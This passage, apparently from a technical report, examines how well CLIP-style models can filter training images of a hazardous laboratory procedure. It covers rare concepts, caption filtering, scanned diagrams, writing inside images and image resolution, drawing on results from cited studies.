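$$P = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *p*ⱼ is the image's score with prompt *j*. The weight *w*ⱼ gets smaller as *p*ⱼ moves away from the median of the class's scores, so one badly chosen description can't have much influence.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods using CLIP's ViT-B/16:

| Prompts for each class | Aircraft | Cars | Flowers | Satellite images | Average of 11 tests |
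|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name in one template | 23.9% | 65.5% | 67.4% | 42.2% | 63.5% |
| Class name in 80 templates | 23.7% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 47.7% | 64.4% |
| 50 CuPL descriptions | 27.9% | 65.4% | 74.5% | 55.3% | 67.9% |
| 50 contrasting prompts, equal weights | 26.1% | 66.6% | 72.4% | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| 50 contrasting prompts, adjusted weights | 26.0% | 66.6% | 73.7% | 60.3% | 69.3% |

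Descriptions help on some tests. They raised accuracy on satellite images by 18 points, perhaps because a phrase about rows of crops gives CLIP more to match than a land-use category does. On aircraft, the best result was only 4 points above using the plain name, and adjusting the weights made no difference. The aircraft score stayed between 25.0% and 26.3% across three sizes of GPT-4.1 and lists of 5 to 30 look-alikes, so a better description writer would probably not have changed much. Replacing CLIP helps far more, since Perception Encoder B, which is about the same size and also works at 224 pixels, scores 57.0%.

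Xue and colleagues tried to find out why descriptions add so little. Across three datasets and three CLIP models, prompts with only the class name averaged 78.2% accuracy, while prompts with only a description averaged 24.3%. On pets, the figures were 88% and 15%. The researchers also swapped one part of the prompt and measured how much the similarity score changed. For aircraft pictures, the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100 as in the softmax, was on average 4.16 higher with the right name than with a wrong one, but only 0.02 higher with a matching description than with a mismatched one. The right name therefore multiplies the odds by about 64, while the right description raises them by about 2%.

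The figure for descriptions may exaggerate the weakness. A phrase like "two engines under the wings" fits dozens of the variants, so many of the mismatched descriptions probably fit the pictures too. The accuracy of description-only prompts has the same problem. Even so, the gap is so large that CLIP must be relying mostly on the names.

This makes it harder to filter images of a procedure that captions rarely name, because the designer has to rely on descriptions. It also limits the earlier advice to list the specific things visible in a picture. The specific texts that helped Novack and colleagues were names of objects common in captions, such as bridges and castles. "Agar plate" is also a name of this kind, but in a description such as "a loop held at a shallow angle to the surface", CLIP may largely ignore everything except the word "loop".

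Cropping the image can bring out small details. Xue and colleagues took nine random crops of each picture and matched them with nine descriptions of each class. With ResNet-50, descriptions alone barely changed aircraft accuracy, which was 17.2% compared with 17.3% for the plain name. Averaging the embeddings of the crops raised accuracy to 18.9%, and their more elaborate matching method reached 19.1%. This gain is small given that encoding nine crops of every picture would raise the estimated cost of embedding a billion images from $1,800 to about $16,000.

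### Guns among animals and household objects

CLIP's filtering results look much better when the harmless images have little in common with the target. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP could find guns in ImageNet. The targets were about 4,000 pictures of rifles, assault rifles and revolvers. The 10,000 harmless pictures came from ten other classes, including koalas, otters, fire engines and desktop computers.

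Croce and colleagues tested CLIP by matching images to images, without text prompts. They collected 500 Flickr photographs of guns and 500 of animals and everyday objects, embedded them all with CLIP, and gave each test picture the label of its nearest neighbour. This correctly labelled 99.1% of the guns and 83.6% of the harmless pictures. With DINO, an image model trained without any text, the figures were 99.0% and 79.9%. Because DINO performed almost as well, the result provides little evidence about how well CLIP connects words with pictures.

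The false-positive rate of 16.4% is surprisingly high for such an easy contrast. The harmless Flickr photographs were of things like dogs, chairs and bottles, so a snow plough or a car wheel had no close match among them and may have ended up nearest to a metal gun. A larger and more varied set of harmless examples would probably lower the rate. At the same rates, a filter run on a billion images, 10,000 of them showing guns, would catch 9,910 of the gun images and wrongly flag about 164 million others.

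None of the harmless classes was easy to mistake for a gun. A test with toy guns, power drills and film props would have been much closer to the laboratory problem. A model can pick out a gun among koalas by the metal, the shape, the background or the person holding it, but it may have to rely on a marking a few pixels wide to tell a real revolver from a replica. The high recall shows that CLIP can use at least one of the broad cues, but not that it can detect such a small marking.

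Testing a filter only against unrelated pictures can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose cosines with a prompt for plate streaking average 0.28 for pictures of streaking, 0.27 for other pictures of people handling agar plates, and 0.16 for unrelated pictures, and that each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. A cutoff of 0.24 finds 91% of the streaking pictures and wrongly flags only 0.4% of the unrelated ones. It also flags 84% of the other agar-plate pictures. Raising the cutoff to 0.34 would reduce that to 1%, but the filter would then find only about 2% of the streaking pictures.

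## Concepts that are rare in the training data

Captions name aircraft variants less often than dog breeds, which probably explains part of CLIP's trouble with aircraft. Captions that name a dangerous laboratory procedure should be rarer still. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a concept's rarity affects model performance, using five training datasets, ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

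### Counting a concept

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Most are objects, but some are scenes or activities, such as "brushing teeth". For each concept, they counted how many training pairs had it in both the caption and the image.

For captions, they reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and indexed which captions contain each word. A concept of several words matched any caption containing all of them, in any order. "Agar plate" would therefore also match a caption about an agar dessert served on a plate.

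The researchers tagged the images with RAM++, a network that labels pictures with items from a given list. They chose it over CLIP partly because CLIP did badly on fine-grained classes. They also used the strictest of three cutoffs because they preferred missing some pictures to counting wrong ones, so the counts are probably too low.

Counting concepts in both captions and images matters because the two often disagree. The caption and image had no concept in common in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36.5% of pairs in YFCC-15M, which consists of Flickr photographs. Hand checks of 200 pairs from each dataset gave similar results, 7% and 40.5%.

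### What a tenfold rise in frequency buys

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency *f*:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold rise in frequency therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. The trend held for both classification and image search, and for both bare class names and full prompts. The table gives average accuracy by the number of matching pairs. CC-3M and CC-12M are smaller sets, with 3 million and 12 million web images.

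| Training data and model | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

For the last model, accuracy rises by 17.8 points over the three tenfold steps from the 1–10 band to the 1,000–10,000 band, so *b* is about 5.9. At that rate, a concept with 100 matching pairs needs another 900 to gain about 6 points, 9,000 more to gain the next 6, and 90,000 more to gain the 6 after that. The straight line is only approximate, since accuracy rises by 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points over the three steps.

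The column for concepts with no matches is the most surprising. Udandarao and colleagues write that accuracy is significantly lower on these concepts than on the others. This is true of the small datasets, but with LAION-400M the larger model scored 60.4% on them, slightly more than on concepts with one to ten matches. Many of these concepts were probably in the data under another name or in pictures that RAM++ missed. CLIP may also recognise some unfamiliar names from their parts, since "red-necked grebe" includes two familiar words. A count of zero in a large dataset therefore doesn't mean that CLIP can't recognise the concept.

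### Is frequency the cause?

Higher accuracy on common concepts does not seem to come only from near-copies of the test images in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million LAION pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and examined a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell, but it was still higher on common concepts than on rare ones. The same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs, whose mix of concepts was deliberately unlike the web's.

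Another possibility is that rare concepts are harder to tell apart. Many of them are bird species and aircraft variants, which have close look-alikes regardless of how often they appear in the training data. The synthetic data helps to rule this out only if its rare concepts weren't also the hard ones. Several experiments described below are more convincing because they change the name or the training data while keeping the test pictures the same.

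### A test set of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test set, *Let It Wag!*, of about 130,000 hand-checked web images covering 290 of the least frequent concepts. The median concept had only 97.5 matching pairs in LAION-400M.

| Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 51.0% |
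| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 63.5% |
| SigLIP, SO400M | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| DFN, ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% |

OpenAI's model lost 30 points on the rare concepts, while DFN lost less than 12. Rarity therefore hurt the best models of 2024 much less than it hurt the original CLIP. More data of the same kind helped less. LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, is about five times the size of LAION-400M, but training on it raised the ViT-L/14 score by only 4.4 points.

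Switching to another web dataset of similar size may not help with a particular rare concept. Concept frequencies in the four datasets used to train CLIP models were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets were collected in different ways. A filter designer can therefore use counts from a public dataset to estimate roughly how often a concept appears in a model's private training data.

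Even deliberate balancing leaves many concepts rare. OpenAI collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each of its search terms, but many terms probably had far fewer. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined the published counts for MetaCLIP, which copied OpenAI's method. The average was about 1,200 pairs per term, and more than half the terms had fewer than 50.

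### The same pictures under different names

Sometimes a concept's name is rare in the training data, but the concept itself is not. In *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a model trained on LAION-400M on the same photographs, using either Latin or common English species names in the prompts. The results below are for ViT-L/14.

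| Test | Latin names found in LAION-400M | Accuracy, Latin | Accuracy, common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 190 of 200 | 6.9% | 76.3% |
| Birds (Aves) | 173 of 200 | 11.1% | 59.0% |
| Mixed species | 468 of 810 | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Flowers | 98 of 102 | 77.3% | 73.5% |

Replacing the Latin names made the model 11 times as accurate on the first bird test. The image encoder could already distinguish most of the birds, but the text encoder didn't match the Latin names to them. Adding written descriptions to the Latin names raised accuracy by less than 4 points on either bird test.

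CLIP probably failed on the birds because their Latin names appear too seldom in the training data. The authors attribute the failures to the absence of Latin names from that data, but this can't be the main reason for the birds, since 190 of the 200 names in the first test appear there. Replacing Latin names with common ones helped little for some groups. On insects, it raised the accuracy of the smaller ViT-B/32 from 2.9% to only 9.8%.

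*The Neglected Tails* extended the idea to ordinary vocabulary. The researchers used ChatGPT to list synonyms for each class, then put the one most frequent in LAION's captions into the prompt. For instance, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as frequent. Across nine test sets, this raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 52.5% to 56.9% and on the rest from 65.7% to 67.8%, narrowing the gap from 13.2 points to 10.9. On aircraft, where a variant has few other names, the gain was 1.3 points.

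A filter designer should therefore try both the everyday and textbook names of a technique, and count how often each appears in public captions. For plate streaking, these might include "streak plate" and "spreading bacteria on a petri dish". Counting is quick, since Parashar and colleagues could search all of LAION-400M's captions in an hour. But a procedure known only to specialists may have no common name, and the designer would then have to use descriptions, which work poorly with CLIP.

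The same caption search can supply training images for a probe. Parashar and colleagues retrieved 500 pictures for each class by searching captions for its synonyms. They then trained a linear classifier on the pictures and combined it with the prompts. Accuracy on aircraft rose from 18.0% to 29.6%. But on the rarest fifth of classes, the version using LAION-400M scored 56.0%, slightly below the better-worded prompts alone. The search may have found too few correctly captioned pictures of those classes.

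### What caption-score filtering removes

Some pictures of rare things are on the web but never reach the training data. Dataset builders commonly drop image-caption pairs with low CLIP similarity scores, as LAION did, and the method works well enough that they keep using it. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested an alternative, which didn't beat these scores. But a pair can score low either because the caption doesn't fit the picture or because CLIP represents the caption poorly.

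*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited CLIP filtering on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DATACOMP, using ViT-L/14 and keeping the top 30%. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English captions, and 48% of those passed the filter. If about 30% of the whole sample passed, only about 20% of the other pairs did. CLIP was trained mostly on English captions, so this is the clearest measured case of a filter discarding captions that its model can't process.

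Languages less common in the collection also tended to have lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification and found it in pictures of people too. Among pictures with a single face, an automatic classifier labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. They caution that the differences don't prove that CLIP penalises the groups themselves, because some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions.

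Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website in the audit. A stock picture of a scientist holding a flask usually has a plain caption that matches it, while a researcher's own photograph of a bench is more likely to have a caption with a sample number or a specialist term. The audit didn't measure technical images, but it is fairly safe to infer that filters discard a larger share of researchers' photographs than of stock pictures.

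The filter's tendency to favour typical pictures may add to the loss. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that selecting generated images by CLIP score favoured typical examples over varied ones. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes, so it is only weak evidence about laboratory images.

The next CLIP model trains on what the filter kept, so it should get fewer examples of whatever the previous model hadn't learned well. If pictures of a technique pass at 20%, like the non-English pairs, instead of 48%, the new model trains on 2.4 times fewer of them. At 5.9 points per tenfold change in the number of pictures, accuracy would fall by roughly 2 points. The loss would be larger if the filter removed nearly all of the pictures, or if several generations of models each filtered the data for the next.

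However, removing mismatched captions also helps with rare concepts. DFN, which had the best *Let It Wag!* score in the table, was trained on pairs selected by a CLIP-like network. On balance, filtering probably helps with a rare bird whose name is in the caption and hurts with a technique that captions mention only in jargon.

Caption filtering also doesn't replace a filter for harmful content. Hong and colleagues traced some pairs to websites with pornographic, violent or extremist content, and about a quarter of those pairs passed the filter, not much below the overall pass rate of 30%.

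### Showing rare pictures more often

Researchers have also tried to correct the imbalance during training. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted the training images into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures. Their method, DynamiCS, then draws more often from small clusters and less often from large ones. If cluster *i* has *c*ᵢ images and each pass through the data uses *T* images in total, the number drawn from it is

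$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, and α = 0 draws equally from every cluster. The best setting was α = 0.2, which draws from a cluster of a million images only about four times as often as from a cluster of a thousand (1,000^0.2 ≈ 3.98).

| Training data | Sampling | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Random | 59.8% | 31.9% |
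| LAION-400M | DynamiCS | 65.0% | 42.1% |
| DataComp, filtered | Random | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| DataComp, filtered | DynamiCS | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Accuracy on rare concepts rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about twice the gain on ImageNet. Because the two versions trained on the same collection for equally long, this is good evidence that frequency itself affects accuracy. With more training, DynamiCS reached 52.0% on the rare concepts, compared with 37.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size, and used about 3% as much compute. On the filtered DataComp data, however, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 65.2% on bird species but fell from 83.7% to 74.7% on cars.

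Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, balanced named concepts instead of clusters. They tagged 128 million images with a vocabulary of 12,253 concepts. At each training step, their program picked 4,096 of 20,480 pairs, favouring concepts that were rare or not yet well represented in the batch. Accuracy on *Let It Wag!* rose from 5.1% to 7.5% with a CLIP model and from 5.2% to 7.0% with SigLIP. The scores are low because both models had short training runs.

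Neither method would necessarily help with a laboratory technique. Photographs of plate streaking would probably fall into a large cluster of general laboratory pictures, which DynamiCS would sample less often. The second method can balance only concepts that are in its vocabulary and that its tagger recognises. Neither method can recover pictures that an earlier filter discarded.

### Would a rare procedure score badly?

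These findings suggest an argument against filtering with prompts alone:

1. CLIP's training data has few captioned pictures of a hazardous procedure.
2. CLIP is less accurate on concepts that have few captioned pictures.
3. CLIP will therefore match pictures of the procedure poorly with a prompt that names it.
4. A filter based on that prompt will miss most of them.

The first premise is plausible, but it depends more on how many captions name the procedure than on how many pictures show it. By the earlier estimate, LAION-400M would contain about 4,000 pictures of the procedure. If every caption named it, the procedure would be in the highest frequency band in the table, where ViT-L/14 averaged 76.7%. If one caption in 40 named it, the procedure would have about 100 matching pairs, similar to the median *Let It Wag!* concept. Designers can check how often captions name their own target by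 searching public captions, without collecting any pictures.

The evidence for the second premise is strong for objects but weaker for procedures, which combine several objects and a sequence of actions. Udandarao and colleagues studied concepts one at a time and left combinations as an open question.

The argument is weakest in the step to the third claim. Accuracy measures whether the right label scores higher than the others, not how high its cosine similarity is. A picture of a rare procedure still contains many common objects, such as glassware, benches and gloves, and a prompt about the procedure will probably mention some of them. CLIP may therefore give the picture a fairly high score without recognising the procedure.

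If so, the fourth claim is wrong as stated, because the filter could find the targets but couldn't separate them from other laboratory pictures. In the extreme case, both groups have the same distribution of scores, and any cutoff flags the same share of each. A cutoff that found 90% of the targets would then also flag 4.5 million of the 5 million harmless laboratory photographs assumed earlier.

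A vision-language model could check those 4.5 million images for about $420 at the price estimated for LlavaGuard, but it would need its own test on rare material. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, failed to recognise the night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION's captions. Current models are much stronger, and a designer can describe the procedure to them at length.

Rarity also limits what a new model can learn from the pictures that a filter misses. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend in image generators, including when people judged pictures of 360 public figures. But the new model may learn more from a few examples than the CLIP model used as the filter did. On the rare concepts in *Let It Wag!*, DFN's ViT-H/14 was right 72% of the time and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 only 34%. A small, old CLIP model is therefore a risky choice for filtering the training data of a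 much more capable model.

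## Diagrams, scanned pages and writing inside pictures

Most of the tests so far used photographs, but a diagram or a page from a manual can explain a procedure better. A drawing of plate streaking can use numbered arrows to show the path of the loop, which a photograph of hands rarely shows. A filter that works only on photographs could therefore miss the most instructive pictures.

### Sorting scanned pages by type

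*Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (Lutsai, 2025) tested CLIP on the archive of an archaeological institute in Prague, which has about 650,000 scanned pages from roughly 1920 to 2020. The institute wanted to sort the pages so that it could send text to text-recognition software and handle drawings and tables separately. Lutsai and a specialist from the institute labelled 48,499 pages using 11 classes: drawings, photographs, drawings with a table, photographs with a table, tables or forms (handwritten, typewritten or printed, each a separate class), plain text (divided the same way), and mixed text.

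Lutsai tested four of OpenAI's CLIP models with nine sets of prompts, each containing one description per class. The descriptions ranged from a few words, such as "a typed text", to full sentences with examples, and language models wrote two of the sets. A tenth version averaged the text embeddings from several sets. On 5,449 test pages, the mean zero-shot accuracy across all these combinations was 35.69%. The best combination, ViT-B/32 with one of the most detailed sets, reached 50.08%. The largest model, which takes images 336 pixels wide, reached only 41.66% with its best set, one of the shorter ones.

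These scores are low even for 11 classes. Mixed text makes up 29% of the labelled pages, so always answering "mixed text" would be right about 30% of the time if the test pages had a similar mix. A simple classifier trained on 298 hand-designed measurements of each page, such as brightness and texture, scored about 75%, but on an earlier scheme with fewer classes.

Lutsai blames ambiguous wording and page types specific to the archive. For example, "typed" is ambiguous because the classes separate typewriter pages from laser-printed ones, and many people would call both typed. Even after training on labelled pages, the largest CLIP model often mistook mixed text for purely typewritten text. A filter wouldn't need most of these distinctions, so 36% probably underestimates how well a prompt picks out drawings.

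### Choosing prompts without labelled pages

Accuracy had no clear relationship with the model or the style of the prompts, and neither larger models nor longer descriptions were reliably better. Without labelled pages, a designer would have had no good reason to pick the combination of model and prompts that scored 50%, and should have expected accuracy closer to the mean of 36%.

Averaging prompts is a reasonable hedge, since the averaged prompts scored above the overall mean. One of the concise sets did too, but Lutsai could identify it only by testing it on labelled pages. About 200 labelled pages would usually be enough to rule out bad wording, such as a prompt set with 36% accuracy when another reaches 50%. Choosing between similar sets takes a larger sample, with around 2,000 pages needed to detect a difference of 3 points.

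### 99% on the test, disagreement on the archive

Lutsai then fine-tuned the CLIP models on about 38,600 labelled pages. The best version of each model scored between 98.97% and 99.14%, about the same as the best image classifiers that use no text. On a larger test set of 14,162 pages, average accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points.

The CLIP models did much worse on the rest of the archive. In *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents*, Lutsai, Křivánková and colleagues (2026) ran CLIP models and image-only classifiers on 649,508 unlabelled pages. The image-only classifiers agreed with one another on more than 90% of the pages, while the CLIP models agreed with any of them on less than 65%. Two versions of the same CLIP model, fine-tuned with different prompt sets, agreed on as little as 19%.

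That last figure limits how accurate the two versions can be. They can both be right about a page only if they agree on it, so they are both right on at most 19% of the pages. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed (100 + 19) / 2, or 59.5%. Fine-tuned versions of this model had averaged 99.06% on the test pages.

Lutsai and colleagues suggest that CLIP overfitted to the labelled pages or that some class descriptions were too broad. Overfitting is plausible, since pages from one document could end up in both the training and test sets. But the same overlap could have affected the image-only classifiers, and they still agreed with one another on the archive. CLIP was trained for seven passes through the data instead of three, and at a higher learning rate, which may have made any overfitting worse. A software error could also cause a drop this large.

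A designer can run the same check without labels by comparing two versions of a filter on a collection. If they disagree on most of the images, at least one of them is unreliable on that collection, though they may both be wrong even when they agree.

### Recognising a diagram and recognising its subject

A prompt that finds diagrams may not find diagrams of the right subject. Researchers test the two abilities separately. *DiagramBank* (2026) lists DocFigure and ACL-Fig as datasets for classifying scientific figures by type, and SciMMIR as a test of matching figures to captions. The page-sorting study measured only classification by type. A laboratory filter also needs to recognise the subject, because the harmless collection will contain many diagrams of cells, circuits and glassware.

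*SciFIBench* (Roberts, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about figures from research papers. In half of them, the model is given a figure and picks its caption from five options. In the other half, it is given a caption and picks the figure from five. Guessing would score 20%.

To make the wrong answers hard to rule out, Roberts and colleagues embedded each figure and its caption with a large CLIP model, joined the two embeddings, and took wrong answers from the nearest other pairs in the collection. People then checked that every question had one correct answer. For comparison, the researchers also tried the computer science questions with wrong answers drawn at random.

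| Model | Pick the caption, random | Pick the caption, look-alikes | Pick the figure, random | Pick the figure, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 92.4% | 41.8% | 96.0% | 42.6% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 89.8% | 36.6% | 90.2% | 35.4% |
| Google's embedding model | 93.8% | 47.6% | 98.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.0% | 74.4% | 99.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 75.4% | 99.0% | 72.2% |

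CLIP's score fell by about 50 points when the wrong answers resembled the right one. On such questions from fields other than computer science, it scored 30.6% and 30.0%, not far above guessing. On 25 questions of each kind, five students averaged 86.4% at picking captions and 78.4% at picking figures, while CLIP scored 48% and 56%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because Roberts and colleagues used the same model to choose the look-alikes. But MetaCLIP and Google's model, which they didn't use for this, had the same trouble. They also favoured questions that earlier or current generative models had got wrong, which put the generative models at a disadvantage too.

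CLIP could probably tell a diagram of plate streaking from a bar chart. It would have much more trouble telling that diagram from one showing another way to spread bacteria on a plate, just as it had trouble telling similar aircraft apart.

More recent work has focused on generative models. *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (2025) tested 18 of them on questions about schematic diagrams, mostly from AI papers, and found that they did much worse than human experts. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. Still, a designer who uses a vision-language model to check CLIP's flags should test that model on diagrams as well as photographs.

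### Words as a shortcut

Roberts and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash without the figures, giving it only the words that text-recognition software had extracted from them. It picked the right caption from among similar ones 48.0% of the time in computer science and 51.0% in other fields. CLIP, which was given the whole figure, scored 41.8% and 30.6%. Gemini did better partly because it is the stronger model, but axis labels and legends evidently reveal much of what a figure is about.

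CLIP also uses the writing in a picture, probably because of how it was trained. The contrastive loss rewards anything that helps match a picture with its own caption among the 32,768 in a batch. Captions of book covers, posters and packaging often repeat the words printed on them, and few other captions in the batch contain the same words. Matching the words is then the easiest way to find the right pair, and it requires little information about the rest of the picture. As a result, the embedding of a picture with prominent writing can lie close to that of any text that uses the same words, whatever the picture shows.

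### Scoring mirrored images

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, reduced this effect with little extra computation by flipping every image left to right before scoring it. They were competing to choose the best training data from DATACOMP's web images, and had noticed that pairs could get high caption scores merely because the picture contained the words of its caption. OpenAI trained CLIP without mirrored images, so it reads reversed writing poorly, but objects such as dogs and ships are still recognizable when mirrored.

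| Caption (shortened) | Ordinary score | Mirrored score |
|---|---|---|
| A cruise ship's deck plan | 0.401 | 0.079 |
| A five-year service warranty | 0.466 | 0.151 |
| A blues album | 0.402 | 0.152 |

When the deck plan is mirrored, its score falls from the top 1% of web pairs to the bottom 10%, by the cutoffs given earlier for this CLIP model. The mirrored image still shows a deck plan, so the high score must have come almost entirely from the writing. Yu and colleagues chose these examples to show the effect, and most pictures would change far less.

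To measure the benefit, they ranked the data by each kind of score, trained models on the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and tested the models on 38 tasks. Filtering by mirrored scores produced clearly better models when the filter kept 40% of the data or less, especially at 10% and 20%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

When Yu and colleagues filtered out pictures with writing, the resulting models were bad at recognising digits, so the researchers put back 1.6 million images containing digits. Accuracy on two digit tests rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 32.9% to 31.8%. A laboratory filter that discarded many labelled figures might similarly weaken the new model's ability to read harmless ones.

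### The labelled figure and the safety poster

Writing in an image can raise its prompt score, which can cause both correct and incorrect flags. A diagram titled "Streaking an agar plate" may score high because of its title, even if CLIP can't make out the arrows. A poster that reads "Wear gloves when streaking agar plates" may also score high because of its text, though it shows only a pair of gloves. The invented scores below illustrate this for the prompt "a diagram or photo of a hand streaking an agar plate".

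| Picture | Ordinary score | Mirrored score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled diagram of streaking | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Safety poster about gloves | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Photograph of streaking, no writing | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With a cutoff of 0.26, a filter using the ordinary scores flags all three pictures, including the harmless poster. With the mirrored scores, it passes the poster but also misses the diagram, the most instructive of the three. Replacing the ordinary scores with the mirrored ones would therefore be a mistake in a removal filter, even though it helped Yu and colleagues choose good training data.

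The drop between the two scores is more useful for diagnosis. A designer could flag pictures by their ordinary score and send those with a large drop to a vision-language model, which can distinguish a warning from an instruction. The designer should first check how the chosen CLIP model handles mirrored writing, since a model trained on flipped images might read it well.

CLIP learned mostly from English captions, so Czech or Chinese labels in a diagram would probably do little to help the filter recognize it. A test set made up only of English textbook figures could therefore overstate the filter's recall.

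Another option is to extract the words from the image and run them through a text filter, such as O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list. This would work best on clean figures. Lutsai found that Tesseract, a widely used text-recognition program, was accurate on sharp, high-contrast scans but often produced garbled text from dark or stained ones.

### A page at 224 pixels

CLIP can use writing in an image only if the writing is still legible after the image is shrunk. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 3,508 pixels high. Fitting the whole page into an input 224 pixels high shrinks it by a factor of 15.7, so each remaining pixel averages about 245 original pixels.

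In 10-point type, a lowercase letter such as "x" is about 1.7 millimetres tall. It is 20 pixels tall in the scan and 1.3 after shrinking, which is too few to tell one letter from another. A black line a quarter of a millimetre wide shrinks from 3 pixels to 0.19, so it darkens the pixels it crosses by only about a fifth, and on yellowed paper it may be hard to tell from the stains.

The same calculation for larger inputs gives these sizes in pixels:

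| Input height | Lowercase letter, 10-point | Capital letter, 24-point title | Line 0.25 mm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| 336 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 0.28 |
| 448 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,120 | 6.4 | 22 | 0.94 |

Letters usually need to be at least 5 or 6 pixels tall to be readable. When a full page is resized to 224 pixels, even the title is borderline, and the labels are still illegible at 448, the resolution of the largest Perception Encoder. Letters in a figure posted on its own stay larger, but are still too small to read. For example, 12-pixel letters in a figure 800 pixels wide shrink to 3.4 pixels when the figure is resized to 224.

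Cropping can remove the title. OpenAI's released CLIP code scales the shorter side of an image to the input size and keeps the central square. On an upright A4 page, this cuts off more than 4 centimetres at both the top and bottom, where titles and captions often are. Padding the page to a square avoids this, as does using a model that accepts other shapes, such as the SigLIP 2 variant described earlier.

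Shrinking a page image preserves its layout much better than its words. Lutsai expected models with inputs of 200 to 400 pixels to recognise tables and broad styles of writing, but thought they probably told typescript from print by the margins and line spacing. This may be why higher resolution made no consistent difference in the page-sorting study. One image-only classifier recognised 85% of mixed-text pages at 300 pixels and a slightly larger version recognised 92% at 384, but the best classifier reached 94% at 224. The fine-tuned ViT-L/14 scored 98.97% at both 224 and 336 pixels. A filter that has to recognise the procedure in a diagram depends much more on small labels and thin arrows, so these results don't show that 224 pixels are enough for it.

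Shrinking an image also worsens the two errors caused by writing. Posters use type large enough to read from across a room. A 5-centimetre letter on a poster 59 centimetres high is still 19 pixels tall when the poster fills CLIP's input. The labels in a textbook diagram may be illegible at the same resolution. CLIP is therefore more likely to flag the harmless poster for its words than to find the diagram by its labels.

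Cutting each page into tiles would restore the detail. At a height of 1,120 pixels, an A4 page needs 20 tiles of 224 pixels, which would raise the estimated cost of embedding a billion images from $1,800 to $36,000. Each extra tile could also produce a false positive, and a tile showing only an arrow and half a dish may not match any prompt. It would be cheaper to tile only the images that look like pages or diagrams, or to send those straight to a vision-language model that accepts larger images.

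## Actions, relations and negation

Higher resolution doesn't help a filter that recognises all the objects in a picture but not what somebody is doing with them. Researchers often say that CLIP treats a sentence as a "bag of words", registering which words occur but not how they fit together. If so, a prompt about pouring a liquid from a flask into a beaker would match almost any picture of a flask and a beaker.

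### Captions with the words rearranged

The description became common after Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, introduced a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Each question pairs a picture with its true caption and one or more false captions that use the same words in a different arrangement. A model passes if the true caption has the highest cosine. These are the results for CLIP's ViT-B/32:

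| Test | How the false captions differ | CLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Two things trade places ("the grass is eating the horse") | 59% | 50% |
| Attributes | Two descriptions trade places ("the open cat and the crouched door") | 62% | 50% |
| Word order, COCO photographs | Four kinds of shuffling | 46% | 20% |
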